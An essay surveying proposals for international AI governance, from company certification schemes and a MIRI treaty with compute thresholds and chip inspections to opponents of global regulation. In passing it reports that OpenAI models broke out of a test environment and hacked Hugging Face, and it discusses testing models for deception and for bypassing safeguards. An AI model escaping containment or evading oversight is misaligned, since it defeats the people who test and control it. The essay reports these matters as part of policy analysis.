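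The United States can cut off access. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It is less clear how the forum would know when to use this power. Altman's models for the forum include aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA, which have very different ways of checking compliance. As SiliconANGLE points out, developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Unless somebody inspected those data centres, the forum would have to trust much of what companies and governments told it.

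### What a safety check contains

Two proposals written for the United States describe more fully what a developer would have to do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, is written mainly for the US federal government, although the company suggests that other governments could adapt it.

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is ten times the example Trager and colleagues gave in 2023. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that lawmakers may then need a threshold based on capabilities.

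Covered developers would test their models for four categories of risk:

- biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three.

A developer would publish a summary of the results. When it released a model materially more capable than its earlier ones, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards, it would also publish a system card describing the tests and the model's abilities and limitations. At least every six months, it would issue a report on the risks of all its public models and any substantially riskier ones it used internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the most capable models, question the developer and publish a review noting any disagreements.

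Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but it offers several ways to do this. An agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found that the risk of catastrophe was significant even with safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more covered models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and could bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

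Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from its first day, and compares it to the FAA. The framework is more cautious and would allow policymakers to begin with a lighter approach. It also does not require official approval before each release. Developers would certify once a year that they had followed their own safety framework, and would face penalties for material misrepresentation. This is closer to continuous supervision than to drug approval.

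In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new body would identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks, which it would update regularly. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with it for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

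The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and a model's attempts to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. The body might revise them every quarter. It would eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance, to keep them from training a model just to pass. If the danger was serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This too is a national design, although it would apply to foreign models offered in the United States, and Hassabis hopes it would lead to shared international standards.

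| Proposal | What the body would judge | Who would run it | What failure would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | National regulation | International organisation | Trade in AI products and possibly chips |
| Kirchschläger (2024) | AI products | UN agency | Market approval |
| Altman (2026) | Countries and companies | US-led forum | Access to frontier models and markets |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | Large developers | National agency | Fines or a ban on new deployments |
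| Hassabis (2026) | Frontier models | US body funded mostly by industry | Access to the US market, once the tests became mandatory |

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Within days of his essay, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, news broke that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that by September the three companies were working on a standards body of their own. At the end of November, however, Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) described legislation as largely stalled.

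Anthropic has also made international proposals. At the G7 summit, Amodei called for countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By September the company had proposed a global AI body, which *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) compares with the one that a group of states had just requested. The agency in the June framework would be national, so its tests and penalties don't show what powers Anthropic would give a global body.

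### Rules that suit the leading companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would help design the system used to assess them. They already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process requires, and Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to find the process much harder. An expensive certificate could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it.

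Company employees also contributed to the academic plans. Lewis Ho worked at Google DeepMind and some of his co-authors at OpenAI, while two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft. Their involvement shows how much a certifier would depend on people from the companies, who know the models best, but it doesn't discredit the plans.

Both company proposals exempt smaller developers. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and Anthropic would exempt companies below its revenue and spending limits. These exemptions answer only part of the objection. Under Hassabis's plan, a start-up would face the full process just as its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. Anthropic's limits avoid that problem, but a small company could train a dangerous model while staying below them.

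The more important safeguards concern who writes the tests and who pays for them. Anthropic itself warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes a step already taken, but voluntary access is weaker protection than an evaluator the company cannot choose. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, goes further by dividing its highest decision-making body into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes.

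Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the executives' offer "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It also argues that the standards should cover how companies treat competitors, because purely technical standards would create the appearance of accountability but little actual accountability.

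These replies show that capture is avoidable, but they depend on provisions that the companies could resist or weaken. The objection is strongest against the early stage of Hassabis's plan, when industry would provide most of the money, help write the tests and decide whether to submit its models. If countries were certified, foreign auditors could notice when a government had become too close to its own AI companies, but certification would not correct an international standard that the companies had already shaped.

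### Countries outside a US-led forum

A US-led forum could leave most of the world subject to rules it had no part in writing. After the G7 lunch, OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of a space for "the different democratic countries" to work together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane later presented American state and federal rules as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. Under that approach, the main decisions might come before any wider negotiation. By contrast, Brookings notes that all 193 UN member states had a seat at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

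Exclusion would also make the certificate less effective. A country has little reason to fear losing American models if it can get good ones elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had stunned observers with its Kimi K3 model and that President Xi Jinping had signalled continued support for open-source AI. In *It's time to set up a global regulatory regime for AI*, Wordliczek wanted every country to belong to an AI regime modelled on ICAO. He expected critics to call such a regime American-driven, and thought that winning over states that insist on controlling their own internet would be one of its designers' most important problems.

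Supporters of starting with fewer countries can point to the FATF, which the G7 founded in 1989. Many states that are not full members follow its standards because they consider it in their interest. Trager and colleagues argue that the possibility of a small agreement may even encourage a broad one, since holdouts know the others can go ahead without them. Ho and colleagues are less sure, because a club of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may find it harder to recruit others later.

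The founders could reduce this difficulty by giving outsiders a say in decisions. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the states that are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, with other seats for less advanced states and for technical and civil society experts. China's capabilities would then qualify it for a seat, and poorer countries would have a voice before they had an AI industry.

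Founders would also have to extend the benefits to any country that meets the standard, which may be the hardest condition for the United States to accept. Trager and colleagues expected a certificate to be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because governments also restrict those exports for other reasons. Amodei's proposal at the G7 would have excluded China from cooperation on both chips and model access. A government that expects to be excluded even if it meets the standard has little to gain from accepting the audits.

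## The case for a treaty body that can inspect and stop development

Certification has little effect if a model is dangerous as soon as it exists. Some researchers therefore argue that nobody should build certain AI systems until there is good evidence that they will be safe. They want a treaty body that could inspect data centres, refuse permission for training runs and stop runs already under way.

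In the pathogen example, the company learns what its model can do by testing it after training. By then a thief could copy the weights or an employee could leak them, and the company has an expensive product it wants to sell. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that audits of finished models are insufficient because advanced systems may gain abilities rapidly during training, so somebody must be able to abort the run. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one.

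### One facility for the most advanced AI

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that a single international consortium, MAGIC, should develop the most advanced AI. It would work in one heavily guarded facility, and its member states would ban such development everywhere else. The plan resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority.

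The ban would depend on two compute thresholds. National authorities would audit training runs above the lower threshold and require reports on them, and would prohibit runs above the higher one by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting the limit at 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would later keep a directory of AI chips and restrict exports to countries outside the treaty.

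Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and redesign them so that people could understand their workings and limits. They would build a more capable system only after proving the previous one safe, and if they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, and all members would share the results. The computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would face prison for disclosing secrets, and their contracts would forbid them to join similar projects after they left.

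Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might work better, although it would be harder to secure. Safety research could also be dangerous. For example, a leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would make the largest models more powerful.

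They do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They also say little about who would control the facility, although governments would have a strong incentive to dominate it because it would have a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A more recent plan would halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, potentially for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted a treaty with a commentary on each article. A shorter version appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

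Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Scher and colleagues also think a halt must be global, because they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

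Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, although the term usually means AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task. Nobody could safely test for that destructive ability, so the article presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

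Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, which would have to agree on every new measure. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the technical rules. In an emergency the director-general could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

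Article IV sets the thresholds.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and the technical body may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer would show inspectors all its code and data, and would use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology.

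The treaty's limit on training computation is low enough that it would have banned DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues say took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose computation because regulators can measure it before a training run begins.

Under Articles V to VII, states would declare where their AI chips are, monitor the factories that make them and let inspectors check how the chips are used. Members could normally sell chips only to other members, which would give countries a reason to join.

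Articles VIII and IX restrict research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which suggests that governments could keep track of a large share of the key people.

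Article X covers inspections and whistleblowers, and Article XI covers disputes. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" by other members. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic pressure, but members might eventually disable the chips of a state that persisted.

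The council's voting rule works well for permitting training runs, because either China or the United States can block a risky one. But inspections prompted by suspicion also need the council's consent, so as drafted, each country could block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious weakness. The treaty partly compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information for their own investigations, but a country that found proof of cheating by the other might have to act on it outside the council.

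Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stronger obligations as political support grows, as states have often done in arms control. States could also phase in chip declarations, starting with the largest data centres. This would suit the inspectors' limited capacity, but would leave more time to hide smaller data centres.

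The halt would last until the dangers were under control. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and a globally monitored development project similar to MAGIC.

### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would go without the benefits of more capable AI. The United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They also admit that an authoritarian government could abuse a system that concentrates AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers.

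Supporters accept the treaty's drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. People disagree about how much weight such estimates deserve. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who expects a secret project to go ahead regardless, could accept this reasoning and still reject the treaty.

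Supporters of the treaty respond to concerns about authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is worse. A company might build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Supporters say that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse of the treaty. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

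A weakness of this reply is that it assumes somebody could control a superintelligence, whereas the main argument for the treaty is that probably nobody could. The two arguments do not contradict each other, since both outcomes are possible, but the threat of a corporate dictatorship counts only to the extent that control is feasible. The American examples show that governments can build such monitoring systems, but not that they use them without abuse.

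A shorter pause would have smaller downsides. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some companies hope instead that AI systems will soon do alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it.

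### How parties would check on each other

A halt would soon collapse if the treaty's members suspected one another of cheating. Companies face the same problem with milder measures. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. It wanted leading developers to be able to verify that their rivals had also slowed down, because otherwise the least cautious would catch up. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic promised to explore the systems needed for a credible pause but gave few details. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues describes such a system in five steps.

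**Locating the chips.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Authorities would look for them through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and satellite images. Scher and colleagues measure a cluster's computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The treaty would still cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

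New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Taiwan's disputed status complicates a treaty, but Taiwan already allows IAEA inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. China is also developing its own chip supply chain.

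Even a small leak of chips would matter. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy roughly 5,000 H100s. Anyone who connected them all and ran them at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in under three days.

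Within 120 days, each state would register every chip cluster above the limit, giving its location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private companies could keep their chips, but small clusters might have to move into larger monitored data centres, where their owners would use them remotely. States have long made similar declarations. The naval powers, for example, listed their largest warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

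Inspectors would need to check how chips are being used, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference). They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun some jobs to check the declarations. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so slow cables between chips could prevent a data centre from training new models while still letting it run existing ones.

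Inspectors, cameras and power meters are available now, but reliable remote monitoring still has to be developed. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that controls inside chips that could resist secret cheating by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure versions might take only months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still held. In 2026, Gomes still listed older chips and large-scale attestation (secure evidence from chips of what they have run) among the practical problems. Until the technology matures, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off.

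It is even harder to tell harmless inference from inference used for forbidden AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was a limited problem because it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to such research. By June 2026 that judgement was outdated, as Anthropic was warning that AI systems might become able to design their own successors.

**Inspecting suspicious sites.** Once the council had approved a special inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials from other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members request inspections of suspected sites. The host could erase files within a day, though it probably could not empty a large data centre.

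Satellites and power meters might not detect a few researchers using ordinary computers. Their colleagues would know what they were doing, so the treaty would ban retaliation against employees, contractors and officials who reported a violation, and against their families. It would also cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from speaking, and other members would offer them asylum. Asylum would probably protect them more than the ban on retaliation, because a government running a secret project is unlikely to respect the rights of the person who exposes it.

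### How a fixed threshold erodes

A fixed compute threshold would lose its effectiveness even with perfect inspections, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho. If the model in the pathogen example took 10²⁵ operations to train, a developer could match it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. After about 2.1 years, the training run would need fewer than 10²⁴ operations and the ban would no longer cover it, though inspectors would still have to approve it.

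After about 6.3 years it would need fewer than 10²² operations, and the developer would not have to tell anyone. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week.

The threefold figure is an average of past progress and may be too low now that AI systems help with AI research. The table shows how much the results depend on this figure.

| Annual fall in computation needed | Years until a 10²⁵ run needs less than 10²⁴ | Years until it needs less than 10²² |
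|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Progress is also uneven. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. A similar discovery would use up almost two years of the treaty's safety margin at once, perhaps with little warning.

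Hausenloy and colleagues recommend continuing to lower the threshold, but the clusters that inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. If the threshold fell threefold each year, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both doubtful in practice and morally undesirable. This is their main reason for restricting research. Without those restrictions, a limit on computation would work for only a few years.

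### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

People who want a strong AI treaty often point to nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates for UN Secretary-General, told the news agency AFP that states should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). A-Baki (Ivonne Baki in some reports), an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, urged the United States and China to reach an agreement, but Lrytas does not report any plan for an institution.

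Uranium and AI chips are both physical goods that inspectors can count. Making enriched uranium or advanced chips requires rare equipment and large industrial plants, and exporting countries can refuse to sell that equipment. The IAEA also shows that an international body can monitor commercial sites on a large scale. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities using some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

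The comparison between chips and uranium weakens once inspectors look at how each is used. Inspectors can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it almost for free, whereas each new bomb requires more uranium. The computation needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little.

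An AI treaty would have to work better than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The world has so far survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

Nuclear inspectors also depend on the country they inspect. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in September 2026 that the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, it had done no checks on the ground there for more than six months, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Such a gap would probably be too long for an AI treaty, because the 5,000 or so chips in the smuggling example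 could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than a month.

Freely downloadable models have no nuclear equivalent. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models. Their treaty's limit on further training would prevent large modifications, but removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation for any practical threshold to prevent it. If the company in the pathogen example had published its model's weights before the treaty took effect, inspectors could do almost nothing about that model.

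Gomes instead argues that if governments restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies that nobody can monitor. He also wants an international body with functions like the IAEA's, but he would let developers keep publishing weights and would build safeguards into the chips that run them. This would preserve access for poorer countries that cannot train their own models. However, his proposal depends on the same immature technology that Scher and colleagues need for remote monitoring, and people can already run smaller models on ordinary computers that lack it.

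Grossi himself opposes global control of AI. In a July 2026 interview, reported in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said that the world of algorithms was too complex for anyone to group together everything happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria. He wanted regulators to work with leading AI companies to secure minimum guarantees, just as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

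Supporters of a treaty can answer that inspectors would count chips and not need to understand every algorithm. This is a good answer for the register of data centres and the monitoring of chip factories, but not for the restrictions on research. To enforce those, officials would have to decide which new ideas in computer science were dangerous and find out whether anyone was secretly pursuing them. Grossi's objection applies most strongly to these restrictions, and the treaty cannot last long without them.

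## The case for regulating demonstrated harm instead

Three groups oppose a preventive global institution for AI, for different reasons. The first thinks that any rule, national or international, should address harm that has actually happened. The second objects to a global authority whatever its rules are. The third wants governments to act early, but by protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories against the misuse of AI rather than by restricting AI developers.

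Someone can hold one of these views without the others. Hassabis's proposed standards body, for example, would eventually test frontier models before release without giving power to any foreign institution. It would satisfy many people who distrust a global authority, but not those who want to wait for evidence of harm.

### Actual and hypothetical harm

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, told them governments should write rules for "practical and actual harm" and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Elon Musk argued that strict rules would hold back a technology that could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 per cent.

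Supporters of this approach argue that a rule against a harm that never occurs still deprives society of the benefits of whatever it restricts. Lawmakers who have not seen the harm must also guess its cause, so they may restrict the wrong thing. American encryption policy is an example. The federal government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so it restricted exports of the software and proposed a back door through which it could read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government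 Intervention*.

One example cannot show that early rules usually misfire, and the approval of new medicines is an obvious counterexample. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that would be counted and rationed under a treaty. That interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

Sam Altman, who attended the same meeting, disagrees with Huang. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman publicly supported Amodei, while Huang called the fears overblown. Musk also supported Amodei, less than two weeks after warning the G20 against strict rules.

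Huang's formula leaves open what counts as actual harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Because this incident actually happened, a rule on how companies contain models during tests could meet Huang's standard. The pathogen example is harder to classify because the model has hurt nobody, but the company has seen it guide an untrained person through dangerous work. If a laboratory result of that kind is enough to justify a rule, Huang's position is compatible with a trigger fixed in advance; otherwise the government has to wait until someone is hurt.

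### What the Carolina Principles commit states to

The ministers at Chapel Hill adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which news reports presented as a victory for Huang's side. The text contains 24 recommendations on research, commercialisation and adoption, but never mentions AI by name. Each of its three lists begins with "We aim to", and the ministers agreed that states should apply the principles flexibly.

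Most of the recommendations concern ways to help new technologies reach the market. Governments would fund basic research, simplify grant applications, buy innovative products themselves and set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company may test a product while the government suspends some of the usual rules. Five recommendations bear more directly on AI regulation:

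- apply the existing rules for each sector to new technologies, where appropriate
- limit new regulation to novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address
- revise rules when technical progress or practical experience shows that they no longer fit
- consider what society loses when it delays or forgoes a technology
- promote voluntary international cooperation.

The preamble calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" but allows them to take part in international discussions.

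The principles are a very weak form of soft law. In the terms that Abbott and colleagues use, they are low on obligation and precision, and they do not authorize a third party to interpret them. They also do not include Huang's distinction between actual and hypothetical harm, so a government could argue that the loss of control over a frontier model is the kind of novel problem that existing law cannot address, and cite the principles in support of a licensing law.

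The principles do not forbid new regulators either, although a White House official had said before the meeting that Washington would press the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The accompanying ministerial statement, issued on 2 September (G20 2026), comes closer to the American view. It affirms that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs, but also supports "risk-based approaches" in particular sectors.

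Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said that all 20 members had agreed after "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). TechRepublic called the result a fragile truce rather than a shared ideology. The wording supports that judgement, because a government with strict AI laws could sign the text without changing them. But Stan points out that national officials often cite G20 language when they act at home, so the text may still make it harder to argue for a new institution.

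### The American objection to a global authority

The US government has objected to international control of AI on broader grounds. On 25 June 2026 it held the second summit of Pax Silica, a group of countries it brought together to strengthen American leadership in critical technologies and their supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports the reasons two senior State Department officials gave there.

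Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic growth, said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. He also criticised countries that try to build and control every layer of the technology within their own borders. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs by letting entrepreneurs, researchers and trusted partners specialise and compete.

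Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, argued that companies, not governments, had built the most advanced technology in the United States. He said that no state-directed rival could keep up if Washington and its partners left their private sectors free. He called it a "myth" that global governance of AI was developing at the United Nations or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body China has promoted.

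The summit also produced a joint statement on AI opportunity that commits countries to policies favouring growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Thirty-five economies signed it, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics complain that Pax Silica is non-binding and centred on the United States. The administration evidently accepts international cooperation on AI as long as it is voluntary and participants do not hand decisions to a central body.

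President Trump put the objection more bluntly in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and he argued that whoever mastered it first would win. He also said that the people now warning about AI had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, points out that Trump's description of climate change as a hoax is false. His comparison is therefore a poor reason to dismiss warnings about AI, and even a mistaken forecast about one danger would be weak evidence about another.

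Trump told the assembly that "we have to be careful" and, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Earlier in September, he had written that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Roytburg adds that the administration had used such power when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and when the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

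The government took these actions without waiting for a court to find that a model had injured anyone. Its conduct is therefore more consistent with defending national authority than with Huang's principle. It wants to be able to restrict a company when it sees fit, and it believes that joining an international body would mean giving up too much sovereignty.

The difficulty is that a frontier model can harm people in countries whose governments have no say over its developer. Under the American position, those countries would get partnership and access to technology, but no way to object if the US government misjudges a risk. International bodies can also notice dangers that cross borders. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate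 threat to financial stability. But the board can only warn and recommend, so an opponent of global authority could value its advice and still reject an agency with more power.

### Preparing society to withstand AI

Kapoor and Narayanan have centred their approach to AI on resilience since 2025, when they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also apply the word to electricity and the internet.

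In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain its outlook with a chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI executives see the power but overlook the obstacles, and that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles but want to keep existing professions and procedures as they are. The three researchers place themselves in the less crowded quadrant, among people who take both seriously.

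Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to change institutions as well as defend them. Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask how regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations, whereas people who doubt AI's promise often stop at pointing out the delay.

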